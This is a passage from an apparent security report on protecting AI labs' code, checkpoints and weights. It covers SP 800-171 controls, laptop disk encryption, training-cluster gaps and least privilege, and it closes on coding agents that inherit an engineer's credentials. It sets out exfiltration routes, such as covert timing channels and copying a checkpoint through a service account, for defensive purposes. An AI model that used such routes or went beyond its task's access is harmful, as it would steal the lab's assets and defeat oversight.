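Defence contractors also mostly assess themselves at present, but a false assessment can be expensive. On 3 November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace contractors. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged that, for long stretches between 2018 and 2024, the companies had no proper security plans, left required controls incomplete and submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not need to identify a data breach, because the companies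 had allegedly claimed payment while knowing that they did not meet their contracts' security terms.

A lab that protects only its own secrets makes no such promise to the government. It could still get into trouble for misleading investors, customers or a court, but only if someone discovered that its statement was false.

Even an honest assessment has limits. MeriTalk reported in September that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, summed up one finding of the CMMC review as "Compliance doesn't equal security" and called compliance a check at a point in time.

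### What the requirements do about insiders

Several requirements limit what an insider can reach, restrict where information can go, or require a record of what happened. How well they protect against an employee with legitimate access depends mostly on the details the lab specifies.

#### Accounts and privileges

Under 03.01.01, a lab decides which types of account may exist, who may use the system and what each account can reach, and it monitors how people use their accounts. It must disable accounts that have expired, have been idle too long or no longer belong to anyone, and any account whose user is found to pose a significant risk. NIST gives the example of reliable evidence that someone intends to use authorised access to cause harm. Disabling that person's account could stop a theft in progress, but only if the lab has found the evidence by then.

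Requirement 03.01.05 (least privilege) limits each user's access to what their assigned tasks require. The lab must review privileges at intervals it chooses and remove those that people no longer need. This requirement probably limits what an insider could steal more than any other, at least where jobs are narrow.

Separation of duties (03.01.04) divides sensitive work so that one person cannot abuse it without an accomplice. NIST suggests, for example, that the people who control access should not also run the audit logs. This makes it harder for an administrator to copy a checkpoint and erase the evidence. It does not constrain a researcher without administrator privileges unless the lab also separates research duties, perhaps by having one group train models and another release copies. A related control, two-person authorisation, requires two people to approve the same action.

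Requirement 03.01.07 prevents ordinary users from carrying out privileged functions and requires the system to log each use of them. NIST's examples of these functions include creating accounts, installing patches and managing encryption keys. Copying a file is an ordinary function on most computers, so a lab that wants the requirement to cover copying checkpoints could list "exporting a checkpoint" as a privileged function in its security plan. Each export would then need a privileged account and leave a record.

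#### Movement of information

Requirement 03.01.03 governs where information may travel, not who may open it. The difference matters for insiders, because an engineer may need to read training code but never need to send it to a personal cloud account. The lab decides which flows to approve and must enforce that decision. NIST's discussion mentions filters that search messages for key words or check document characteristics, which is roughly what DLP software does, but a lab can meet the requirement without them.

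The rule for network traffic, 03.13.06, is stricter. It requires a system to block all incoming and outgoing connections by default and allow only those the organisation has approved. On a training cluster, a lab can keep the list of approved destinations very short. This is much harder on engineers' laptops, because engineers need websites, code libraries, video calls and online tools to do their work. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an engineer can upload code to a personal account there over an approved connection.

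The media use requirement, 03.08.07, covers USB drives and other storage. The lab must restrict or prohibit whichever types it lists, and must prohibit removable media that have no identifiable owner. A strict lab could ban all removable storage, while a relaxed one could ban only unlabelled drives, which would let an engineer keep using a drive by putting a name on it. Requirement 03.01.20 prohibits staff from using outside systems, including their own computers, unless the organisation has specifically authorised those systems.

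Requirement 03.13.04 aims to stop one user of a shared resource, such as memory, from finding what a previous user left there. On a shared cluster, a program should not be able to read fragments of somebody else's model from a chip's memory. The requirement is easy to overestimate because NIST's discussion excludes covert channels, in which two programs pass information by manipulating something they share. For example, a program with access to secrets could switch a processor between busy and idle in a pattern that a second program, with an internet connection, measures and decodes.

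This omission matters more for small assets than for large ones. A covert channel carrying 1,000 bits per second would take about 500 years to leak two terabytes of weights, but only 80 seconds to leak a 10-kilobyte document describing a new training method. Most employees would find it easier to photograph the document, so a lab has more urgent gaps to close. Covert channels become more important when a lab relies on isolation to contain its most sensitive projects.

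#### Logs

The audit and accountability family contains eight requirements. A lab chooses which events to log (03.03.01), and each record must show what happened, when, where, the outcome and who was involved (03.03.02). The lab must protect the logs from tampering and let only some of its administrators manage them (03.03.08).

Whether logs help with copying depends on which events they record. In its discussion of 03.03.01, NIST notes that an organisation may need the ability to log every file access but use it only in specific circumstances, because it can slow systems down. A lab could follow that advice and record failed sign-ins and account changes, but not successful downloads of code. An insider with legitimate access rarely fails to sign in, so the log would contain almost nothing useful about that person.

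Under 03.03.05, the organisation must review its logs for inappropriate or unusual activity, as often as it decides, and compare records from different systems. A download from the repository or an upload to a website may look like normal work on its own, but an analyst who sees both a minute apart has a reason to ask questions.

The time limits a lab sets under different requirements have to be compatible. Under 03.03.03, the lab keeps logs for as long as its own retention policy requires. If it reviews them every 90 days but deletes them after 60, a third of them will be gone before anyone reads them. An assessor who checks each requirement separately could miss this.

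#### Departures

When someone leaves, 03.09.02 requires the organisation to disable their access within a period it sets, revoke their credentials and recover security-related property such as keys and badges. When someone changes jobs internally, the organisation must confirm which access they still need and change their permissions to match.

Like the SOC 2 criteria on access, these steps do not address copying done before the person leaves. The training requirement, 03.02.01, should help earlier because it covers recognising signs of an insider threat. NIST's examples include long-term dissatisfaction, unexplained money, workplace violence and attempts to reach information that the job does not require, but a contented engineer who has quietly accepted a competitor's offer may show none of these.

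#### Encryption

Requirement 03.13.08 calls for encryption that prevents unauthorised disclosure of the information in storage and in transit, and 03.13.11 lets the organisation choose the type of encryption. For mobile devices, 03.01.18 requires encryption of either the full device or a protected container on it. NIST notes that only some organisations treat laptops as mobile devices, but laptops that hold secrets come under 03.13.08 either way, so Revision 3 partly overlaps with the disk encryption on xAI's list.

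A lab would do better to name an algorithm and a FIPS-validated product in the blank that requirement 03.13.11 leaves for the type of cryptography than to write "industry-standard encryption", which is too vague for a reader to check. The encryption would still not hinder an insider with legitimate access.

### One team, two sets of values

In this example, a team of 40 researchers shares a code repository and a store of checkpoints. The team has eight projects, and each researcher works on two. The table uses invented values to show two ways for the lab to apply 03.01.01 and 03.01.05 to the team.

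| Part of the requirement | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Types of account allowed (03.01.01) | Personal, service and shared team accounts | Personal accounts, and service accounts with a named owner |
| Access for each account (03.01.01) | One "research" role that opens everything | A separate role for each project |
| Disabling idle accounts (03.01.01) | After 180 days | After 30 days |
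| Telling account managers that someone has left or transferred (03.01.01) | Within 30 days | Within one hour |
| Telling account managers that someone's need to know has changed (03.01.01) | Within 90 days | Within one day |
| Access needed for assigned tasks (03.01.05) | The task is "improving the model" | The tasks are the researcher's two projects |
| Reviewing privileges (03.01.05) | Every three years | Every month |

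In the loose version, all 40 researchers can open and copy the code for any project, compared with an average of ten per project in the strict version. If a researcher stops working on a project on 1 March, the strict lab's account managers learn of it by 2 March. The loose lab's managers may not learn of it until 30 May, and even then they would leave the researcher's access unchanged, since the research role still covers the project.

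An assessor following SP 800-171A could record both versions as satisfied. Each lab has filled in its blanks, and the assessor would then compare each lab's practice with that lab's own values. As with SOC 2, the stricter lab can look worse in the results, since a manager who took two days to report a change would break the rule only at that lab.

An assessor could challenge the loose version on one ground. The rule that access must be necessary for assigned tasks has no blank for the lab to fill in, and the whole team probably doesn't need access to everything. The lab would reply that it assigns researchers to improve the whole model and wants them to borrow ideas from one another. Many labs work this way, and Revision 3 has no rule on how narrowly to define a task, so the assessor might well accept the answer.

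Under the strict version, researchers have to wait for permission to look at a colleague's work, and some useful ideas will not spread. It also doesn't guarantee quick removal of access when people leave, transfer or no longer need it. The parameters for these cases limit only how long it takes to notify account managers, and neither 03.01.01 nor 03.01.05 sets a deadline for removing the unneeded privileges afterwards. A lab that wants quick removal should add its own deadline to the security plan.

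To avoid suspicion that it chose convenient values, a lab can start with the Pentagon's public ones and explain each departure from them. If the lab discloses its own values, readers can also check where the two sets differ.

### What SP 800-172 adds

NIST publishes a companion standard for CUI that belongs to critical programmes or high-value assets. Organisations apply its enhanced requirements on top of SP 800-171. The standard is designed to counter advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced attackers, often working for states, who try to stay inside a system for a long time. It fits frontier weights more closely than the moderate baseline does.

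*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the February 2021 edition. NIST skipped Revision 2 and numbered it Revision 3 to match SP 800-171. According to NIST's announcement, it expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security. Network segmentation divides a network into parts so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. A lab could use it to separate the machines that store weights from those that researchers use every day. A companion document, SP 800-172A, contains the assessment procedures.

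Requirement 3.1.1e was the most useful item in the 2021 edition for protecting against insiders. It called for dual authorisation, in which two authorised people must approve a critical or sensitive operation, and its discussion gave insider threats as the reason. A lab could apply it by requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies weights out of secure storage.

NIST's announcement does not mention dual authorisation as either kept or dropped in the new edition. A lab that cites SP 800-172 as the basis for a two-person rule should therefore give the edition and the requirement number. "Aligned with SP 800-172" is not enough, because organisations do not have to apply every enhanced requirement.

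CMMC Level 3, which the Pentagon uses for its most sensitive unclassified work, adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 to the 110 in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, but it omits 3.1.1e, the rule requiring two people to approve sensitive operations. Contracts cannot currently require Level 3 under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* for the suspension. A lab that wants two people to approve the release of its weights will have to choose that rule itself and write it into its security plan.

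## Encrypting laptops and workstations

Under SP 800-171, a lab can choose how to encrypt devices that hold its secrets. For most laptops, the obvious choice is the operating system's built-in disk encryption, which is FileVault on Macs and BitLocker on Windows. Both encrypt the data with one key and protect that key with others. The arrangement of these keys determines which thefts the encryption can prevent.

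### From the password to the data

Both systems use AES, the US government's standard cipher, which uses a secret key to turn 16 bytes at a time into 16 unreadable bytes. On its own, AES would turn identical blocks into identical output, so anyone examining the drive could see where data repeats. A method called XTS avoids this by mixing in a value that depends on where the block sits on the drive:

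C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original block, C is the encrypted block, E is AES encryption with the first key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The computer gets T by encrypting the sector number with a second key and adjusting the result for each block in the sector, so the same text looks different in every place it appears. XTS hides data but does not reliably reveal tampering, because the output is the same size as the input and leaves no room for a checksum.

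Macs with an M1 chip or later use 256-bit AES keys, according to Apple's *Data Protection overview*, while Windows uses 128-bit keys by default. The difference hardly matters if a computer is stolen, because trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10 billion billion years. Attackers go after the password, the security chip or the running computer instead.

#### FileVault

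A Mac with Apple silicon encrypts its internal storage even when FileVault is off. Apple's *Volume encryption with FileVault in macOS* explains that a volume encryption key encrypts the data, and a key encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the volume key. With FileVault off, the only protection for the volume key is a unique number built into the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The Mac can therefore unlock its storage without a password.

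Turning on FileVault adds the user's password to that protection. This takes effect immediately because the data is already encrypted. When the Mac starts, the user enters the password, and the Secure Enclave combines it with the built-in number to unwrap the two keys in turn. The main processor never handles the keys directly. A thief who copies the storage cannot guess passwords on a faster machine, because every guess needs that particular chip. *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* explains that Apple also ties the key encryption key to measurements of the Mac's software.

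Each person who can unlock the Mac has their own copy of the key encryption key, wrapped with their own password, so they can change the password without re-encrypting the drive (The Eclectic Light Company, *How keys are used in FileVault and encryption*, 2025). The recovery key can also unlock the volume if the user forgets the password.

#### BitLocker

BitLocker uses a similar chain of keys. A full volume encryption key encrypts the data, a volume master key encrypts that key, and one or more "protectors" encrypt the master key. According to Microsoft, BitLocker stores the first two keys on the drive in encrypted form.

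The usual protector is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that measures the computer's start-up software. If the measurements match the expected values, the TPM releases the master key. If someone has altered the start-up software or moved the drive to another computer, BitLocker requires a 48-digit recovery password. Recovery does not involve the TPM, so it still works if the chip fails.

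By default, the TPM unlocks a BitLocker drive without any input from the user before Windows starts, and the Windows sign-in screen then keeps a thief out. A company can also require a PIN, without which the TPM will not release the master key. FileVault always requires the user's credentials during start-up. Linux workstations, common in AI research, usually use LUKS, which also wraps one data key with several other keys.

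### Setting it up and checking it

A lab normally encrypts laptops and workstations through a device management service, software that applies settings to employees' computers and reports on them. A computer that leaves the office before its recovery key is stored can be hard to fix later.

#### 1. Enforce encryption

Administrators can require FileVault during a new Mac's initial setup, according to Apple's *Manage FileVault with device management*. From macOS 26.4, FileVault turns on by default during setup, but the management setting is still useful because it can stop users from turning FileVault off. On a Mac already in use, FileVault turns on when the user next logs in or out, and the administrator decides how often the user may postpone it.

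Many Windows computers turn on BitLocker automatically. However, Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* warns that a computer with only local accounts remains unprotected even though its data is encrypted, because the key is stored unencrypted on the same drive. Anyone with administrator rights can also turn BitLocker off, and engineers often have those rights on their own machines.

Windows can block writing to unencrypted USB drives. This protects data if an employee loses a drive, but it does little against an insider, who can encrypt a drive with their own password and open it at home.

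An auditor should read the enforced settings and look for exempt groups and lenient rules for postponing encryption. The auditor can also compare the service's list of computers with purchase records and with the machines that have recently connected to the code repository. A computer that appears only in the repository's records may be a personal laptop that the lab doesn't control.

#### 2. Store the recovery keys

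Forgotten passwords and faulty updates can lock people out of encrypted laptops. Windows Central's *Microsoft fixes annoying BitLocker lockout* reports that an April 2026 security update could send some PCs with certain TPM settings into BitLocker recovery. A lab that hadn't stored the recovery keys could lose any data kept only on those laptops.

A managed Mac can encrypt its recovery key with a certificate from the device management service and send the encrypted key to that service, which can replace the key after each use. Windows can save recovery passwords in the company's directory of users and computers. Administrators should keep BitLocker from turning on until this backup succeeds, because BitLocker does not retry a failed backup.

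Anyone who has both the laptop and its recovery key can open the drive without the user's password. The auditor should therefore check who can read the stored keys and review the log of who has read them. Microsoft cautions that a log entry for a successful backup doesn't prove the key is still stored, because someone may have deleted it later. A better check is to match the recovery key identifiers on a sample of laptops to those in the directory, then unlock a spare laptop with its stored key.

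#### 3. Require a start-up secret where the risk calls for it

Macs with FileVault already require a password at start-up, so this decision mostly concerns Windows. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* recommends the TPM alone against an unskilled thief. Against a skilled attacker with plenty of time, it recommends a TPM with a long PIN that includes letters and symbols, along with disabling sleep. Microsoft's BitLocker FAQ, however, suggests that the TPM alone is likely to be sufficient on newer hardware when combined with measures such as device lockout.

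A lab has good reason to follow the stricter advice for laptops that hold unreleased research code, because people have recently found several ways around BitLocker. Microsoft released a fix in April 2025 for a flaw that required physical access, according to Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025), and Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2026) lists another flaw from April 2026. A third flaw, YellowKey, became public in May 2026 along with working demonstration code. Action1's *CVE-2026-45585* says that a TPM with a PIN protected against it, and Microsoft's June updates fixed it. Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-50661 Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* covers a July flaw that customers must act to fix.

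Installing updates promptly fixes these flaws on laptops the lab still has. A stolen laptop that stays switched off never receives updates, so a thief can wait for someone to publish the next flaw. A PIN can reduce that risk.

Users forget PINs, and computers that require one at startup cannot restart unattended to install updates. For office workstations, BitLocker's Network Unlock feature can skip the PIN while the machine is on the company's wired network. An auditor can check that the list of protectors includes a PIN, and that the lab has set a minimum PIN length and disabled sleep on the laptops it considers high-risk.

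#### 4. Verify every computer

Windows administrators can get a status report for each drive with a single command. The fields below, from the example in Microsoft's *BitLocker operations guide*, are the most useful to an auditor.

| Field | Value to expect | What a different value could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Volume status | FullyEncrypted | Encryption has not finished or never began |
| Protection status | On | Someone has suspended BitLocker, leaving a readable key on the drive |
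| Encryption method | XtsAes128 or XtsAes256 | The drive does not follow the lab's policy |
| Key protectors | A TPM, with a PIN if required, and a recovery password | The start-up secret or the means of recovery is missing |

Protection status is the easiest field to overlook. Administrators sometimes suspend BitLocker for a firmware update and forget to resume it. The drive is still fully encrypted, so it would pass a check that covers only whether drives are encrypted. A Mac with FileVault off could pass the same check. The auditor should ask whether the key depends on something a thief wouldn't have.

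Device management can collect this information from every computer, which is better than sampling 25. A laptop that last reported two months ago should count as unknown. Some labs may also want their sign-in system to block computers that fail the check or stop reporting.

#### 5. Lock or wipe lost computers

When an employee reports a lost Mac, an administrator can send a command that erases its media key, which wraps the volume keys. This makes the data unreadable at once, without overwriting the whole drive. But the command cannot reach a Mac that is offline, so in many thefts the encryption itself has to protect the data. The lab should also cancel the laptop's saved sign-in tokens on its servers, which works even if the laptop is never turned on.

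To test this step, an auditor can compare the time of each loss report with the time of the wipe command. A record that the computer carried out the command is much stronger evidence than a record that someone sent it.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that carry out encryption. Independent laboratories test each module, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) reports over 1,000 active validated modules.

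A FIPS 140 certificate is evidence that a component does its cryptography properly, but it does not show whether an engineer's laptop has disk encryption turned on. The certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module, for example, gives the version of the standard (FIPS 140-3), the security level (1, the lowest of four) and an expiry date in November 2031. It applies only "when operated in approved mode", which means with particular settings.

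*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September 2026 as the date when certificates for FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, moved to the historical list. The modules did not stop working or become unsafe as a result, and according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the validation programme still supports their use in existing systems. For new purchases, a buyer who needs validated encryption should ask for FIPS 140-3.

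This change affects BitLocker. MyWorkDrive's *FIPS-Validated Encryption for CMMC*, a vendor guide written before the deadline, said that the FIPS 140-2 certificates for the Windows 11 modules behind BitLocker would expire on 21 September and that Microsoft had FIPS 140-3 versions under review. Microsoft's *BitLocker Dump Filter FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy Document* (May 2026) covers one BitLocker component on Windows 11 version 22H2. In June, Microsoft was fixing YellowKey in the later versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1.

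Validation generally lags behind software releases. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received its certificate about 19 months after the release of the version with new algorithms. A lab may therefore have to choose between running older software with validated modules and installing updates with modules not yet validated.

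Federal agencies have little freedom to use unvalidated cryptography, because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats it as no protection. A lab protecting its own secrets can decide whether to use it, and prompt security updates probably matter more to the lab than a current validation certificate. If the lab claims to use FIPS-validated encryption, it should be able to give the certificate number and status, the operating system version and the mode in use.

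FileVault also has a broader certificate. NIAP's *Apple macOS 26 Tahoe* (2026) reports on an independent evaluation of FileVault as a complete product for protecting data at rest on Macs. NIAP, a US government programme, states that the report is not an endorsement.

### One laptop in five states

Suppose a researcher's laptop holds training code, design notes and saved sign-in tokens, and the lab has turned on disk encryption and configured it correctly. How well the encryption protects this data depends on what happens to the laptop.

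Encryption protects the data on a computer that is stolen while powered off. On a Mac, the thief needs a user's password or the recovery key, and moving the storage to another computer does not help. On a Windows laptop without a startup PIN, the thief can start the computer and reach the sign-in screen. The data is safe as long as the password is hard to guess and Windows has no flaw that lets the thief get around it. A startup PIN keeps the thief from reaching the sign-in screen.

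Encryption only partly protects a laptop stolen while asleep, because open documents remain in memory and the drive is usually still unlocked. Apple's *Data Protection classes* explains that on a Mac the security boundary is logging in and out, and the volume key remains available as long as the volume is mounted. Locking the screen does not remove the key. Microsoft warns that a sleeping Windows computer is vulnerable to attacks that read its memory through a hardware connection. The thief still cannot read the drive by removing it, but anyone who gets past the lock screen can open the files. Shutting the laptop down before travelling avoids this problem. On Windows, hibernating also locks the drive, but without a startup PIN it unlocks automatically when the laptop wakes.

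While a user is signed in, encryption does not protect the data from that user or from software running with the user's permissions. When a program asks for a file, the operating system checks whether the user may read it. If so, the computer decrypts the relevant sectors and gives the program readable data. This process does not depend on what the program will do with the data, so a text editor, a web browser uploading to a file-sharing site, a malicious software package and an AI coding agent all get the same readable copy.

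This is how disk encryption is meant to work, since engineers cannot edit code that stays encrypted.

Encryption also does not protect the data on a laptop kept by a former employee who knows the password. The password unlocks the drive without contacting the company's servers, so closing the person's online accounts does not block access to files already on the laptop. Changing the recovery key does not help, because the former employee does not need it. The lab has to get the laptop back or wipe it while it still connects to the internet.

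Laptop encryption does not protect files that someone has already copied to a personal cloud account. The browser read the files in decrypted form and sent them over an encrypted connection to the cloud provider, which decrypted them on arrival. The provider may well encrypt its own drives, but it will decrypt the files for the account holder. Wiping the laptop at this point could destroy evidence of what the person copied.

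### Encryption that travels with a file

File-level encryption protects individual files instead of a whole drive. Windows includes the Encrypting File System, which keeps users of the same computer from reading each other's files. Apple lets developers give files their own keys, and files in the strictest protection class become inaccessible soon after the last user logs out of a Mac.

Full-disk and file-system encryption do not protect a file once its owner uploads it, because the browser receives the readable version. A password-protected archive stays encrypted wherever it is copied, but the engineer who made it knows the password and can still open it.

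Rights management goes further: the lab encrypts a document, and the reader's software must get a key from a server that checks the reader's identity. The lab can forbid printing or forwarding and can withdraw access later. If a former employee has a protected design document in a personal cloud account, the server can refuse to provide the key. Some systems let people open documents offline for a set number of days, so withdrawal may not take effect immediately.

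Rights management suits written documents about algorithmic insights better than it suits code or weights. Compilers, code editors and training programs generally need ordinary files, so engineers would have to remove the protection before working. Rights management also cannot stop an authorised reader from photographing the screen. A lab could reasonably use it for the few documents that explain its most valuable methods, and rely on access limits and monitoring, including data loss prevention software, for the rest.

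## Extending the controls to research code, training clusters and checkpoints

Disk encryption protects the laptop where a researcher first writes down an idea, but the idea is then kept mostly on other machines. Following one idea through a lab shows which machines hold it and which of xAI's three items covers them.

### The route of one idea

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model to the same quality with 10% less computing. She writes a page of notes and 200 lines of code on her laptop, then uploads the code to the repository for colleagues to review. If the lab has one shared repository, like the one Reuters described at OpenAI, people on unrelated projects can read the code too.

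The researcher tests the method with a few small training runs. An experiment tracker, a service that records each run's settings and results, plots the new method against the old one. The tracker shows which of the lab's ideas worked and which failed, and a competitor with that information could skip a lot of expensive testing. Security teams can easily overlook it because it holds no weights and little code. The researcher posts the graph in a chat channel, and a colleague writes a design document. That document may be the most useful file to a thief, since it explains in plain language what the code does and why.

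If the results hold up, the lab uses the method in a large run on its training cluster, thousands of connected servers with specialised chips called accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, divides such a data centre into four zones. Accelerators work in the computing zone and save their results in the storage zone. Users sign in through the access zone, which also handles data entering and leaving, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

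The training run writes checkpoints to storage, and an evaluation team loads some of them to test the model's abilities and safety. The lab then copies the finished weights to its serving fleet, the servers that answer customers. Outside suppliers may handle parts of this route, such as a cloud company that owns the servers or a firm that hosts the tracker.

The table shows which of the three protections normally covers each place, assuming the lab sells access to its models, has a SOC 2 Type II report on that service and applies SP 800-171 to a written list of its own secrets.

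| Place | What a thief would find | SOC 2 Type II report | SP 800-171 | Full-disk encryption of staff devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Code, notes, sign-in tokens | Usually, for staff who run the service | Yes, if it holds listed secrets | Yes, if someone steals the device |
| Code repository | Training code and its history | Changes to the service, but not always who reads research code | Yes, if the list includes the code | Only copies on laptops |
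| Experiment tracker | Settings and results of every run | Rarely | Yes, if the lab remembers to list it | Only downloaded results |
| Chat and documents | Explanations of methods | In part | Yes, but marking is difficult | Only downloaded copies |
| Training cluster | Running code, weights in memory | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint store | Complete copies of unreleased models | Rarely | Yes | No |
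| Evaluation | Unreleased models and test results | Rarely | Yes | Only downloaded results |
| Serving fleet | Released weights, customers' data | Yes | Yes, if the list includes the weights | No |
| Outside suppliers | Whatever the lab sends or stores there | Often only through the supplier's own report | Only if the lab's contract requires it | Only if the supplier encrypts its own devices |

Data centres usually encrypt their storage separately, which protects the data on stolen or discarded drives. Programs on the cluster still receive readable data, just as programs on a signed-in laptop do.

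The SP 800-171 column looks the strongest, but most of its entries would change to "no" if the lab applied the standard only to its weight storage. A SOC 2 report is most informative about the serving fleet, which the model reaches only after training. A lab may have no outside check on the stages between the repository and the serving fleet.

### Gaps in the general standards

Even if a lab applied SP 800-171 to its whole cluster, parts of the standard would fit badly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-171, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. It examines whether each assumption the standards make about a system's design, its points of enforcement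 and what defenders can see holds for a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

The foundation concluded that the most common standards were not designed for AI training. Many of their controls still apply, but the standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and they lack common terms for events such as weight theft. Labs and data centre operators therefore either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, which outsiders cannot easily compare.

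#### Traffic inside the cluster

Most network security concentrates on the perimeter, where a firewall can inspect traffic entering or leaving, but most traffic in a training cluster travels between servers. The accelerators each calculate how the weights should change based on their share of the data, then combine their results over the internal network before the next step. Many clusters use remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without the operating system handling each transfer. Monitoring software in the operating system therefore captures little of this traffic, and an inspection device between the servers would slow training.

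SP 800-171 requires systems to block all connections except approved ones. A lab could still comply by approving every connection between the servers in a training run, but that would not reveal what the servers send one another.

#### Management networks and firmware

Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server, change its start-up settings or install firmware (the low-level software built into components), even if the main operating system has crashed. The foundation warns that an attacker who controls the management network could spread from one server to the whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system or a replaced disk. A lab also has little power to demand better firmware, because only a few companies make the main AI components.

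An insider who is an administrator could use the management network to change a server without leaving a trace in its operating system's logs. A lab that separates duties under SP 800-171 should therefore keep the people who run this network from also controlling the logs. This method matters less when the insider is an engineer who already has permission to read code and so does not need it.

#### Checkpoints and monitoring

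The foundation describes a checkpoint as both a way to recover a long training run and a portable copy of the model. Labs save checkpoints often because hardware fails often. According to Guo and Tomlinson, failures in the largest clusters occur daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a run that has lasted weeks.

Suppose a training run saves a 12-terabyte checkpoint, the size calculated earlier for a trillion-weight model, every hour. It would write an average of 3.3 gigabytes per second, and 60 days of checkpoints would fill about 17,000 terabytes if the lab kept them all. A thief who copied only the two terabytes of weights would add traffic equal to one-sixth of a single checkpoint. An alarm based on traffic volume inside the cluster would probably miss this. The copy should be much easier to notice where data leaves the cluster, so egress limits belong there.

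The foundation found that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with a training cluster. Stopping a run to investigate an alarm is also expensive. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a day costs $4.8 million, so a lab has a strong reason to let the run continue while it investigates. The lab should decide in advance which alarms justify a stop, since the engineers on duty will be reluctant to order one.

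Guo and Tomlinson also criticize traditional audits for relying on snapshots while models and data change constantly, a criticism that applies to both SOC 2 examinations and SP 800-171 assessments. They therefore recommend automated logging wherever people or programs access the data, but concede that doing this without slowing the cluster is a major engineering challenge.

#### The foundation's recommendations

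The foundation recommends that labs start with the high baseline of SP 800-53 and document where accelerator and management networks need substitute controls. This baseline is more demanding than SP 800-171 and would add the control for detecting unusual account use.

Labs should treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems, with strong access controls and checks that nobody has altered the files. They should put management networks in the most protected tier, isolate them, monitor them where possible and vet firmware suppliers. The foundation also wants a shared classification of AI incidents, with response plans for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training data.

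These steps are sensible, but the analysis is a survey of standards, so it can identify omissions but not how often thieves exploit them. It also focuses on training centres with a single owner, which leaves out the problems of rented clusters and servers that handle customer requests. Guo and Tomlinson cover some of those problems, including the risk that one customer's data remains in an accelerator's memory for the next customer to read. Their work is also an initial draft, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September.

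### Why research strains least privilege

Least privilege depends on knowing what access each task requires, which is hard to predict in research. If a training run's results suddenly get worse, the cause could be the data, the training method, the network software or a faulty chip. The engineer on duty at 3 a.m. may need to read code from four teams and cannot wait for four managers to approve access. Researchers also need to browse other teams' code during routine work, because it often contains the solution to their own team's problem.

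A large shared run usually operates under a service account, which belongs to a program, so that it can continue when engineers go home. Anyone who can change the run's code can use all of that account's permissions. A researcher who cannot open the checkpoint store from her own account could submit a job that runs under the service account and copies a checkpoint to a folder she can open. The storage log would show only the service account, which routinely reads checkpoints.

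A lab can reduce this risk by giving each project its own service account and recording who submitted each job. It can also grant read and write access separately, because a training run has to write new checkpoints and read the latest one after a failure, but rarely needs last month's. Nobody can approve thousands of checkpoints as the run writes them, so it makes more sense to require human approval for copying one out of the store.

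#### Openness and its cost

There is a strong case that openness makes research more productive. Staff who can read one another's code find mistakes, avoid repeating work and combine ideas that their managers would not have thought to connect. Algorithmic insights also lose value as competitors discover them independently, so a lab that slows its research to protect its current methods might lose more than it would from theft.

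The security argument is that the risk of openness is easy to underestimate, because the benefits appear every day, while a theft may go unnoticed for years and cannot be undone. Openness also determines how much one dishonest person can take. If 2,000 people can read a project instead of ten, the lab has to trust all 2,000 with it.

The two arguments conflict less over weights than over code, because few of the people who need to run a model need a copy of its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending labs against the most capable states, therefore puts systems that need the weights inside "Weight Enclaves". These run only code that the lab has tested and signed, and interactive coding is prohibited there. Researchers can experiment more freely on a wider network outside the enclaves, which is also disconnected from the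 internet.

This arrangement would stop the researcher's copying job if the testers noticed what the job did. It would also slow researchers who study a model's internal workings. They typically look at one result before deciding what to try next, and under the draft they would have to send each new piece of code for testing and signing.

For most labs, the reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary code open and restrict the weights and the few most important methods, which is roughly what OpenAI says it does. Deciding which methods to restrict is difficult. In the example, the researcher's 200 lines were in the shared repository before anyone knew they worked.

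### When an agent works with an engineer's credentials

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a task. In the simplest arrangement, an engineer starts one on her laptop and it uses her account and saved sign-in tokens, so its requests to the repository look the same as hers.

The lab authorised the engineer's access and holds her responsible for it, but she did not choose each file that the agent opened. If she asks it to repair one failing test, it may need a dozen files, yet it can read everything she can. Even if the lab followed least privilege when it set her permissions, it may have given the agent far more access than its task requires.

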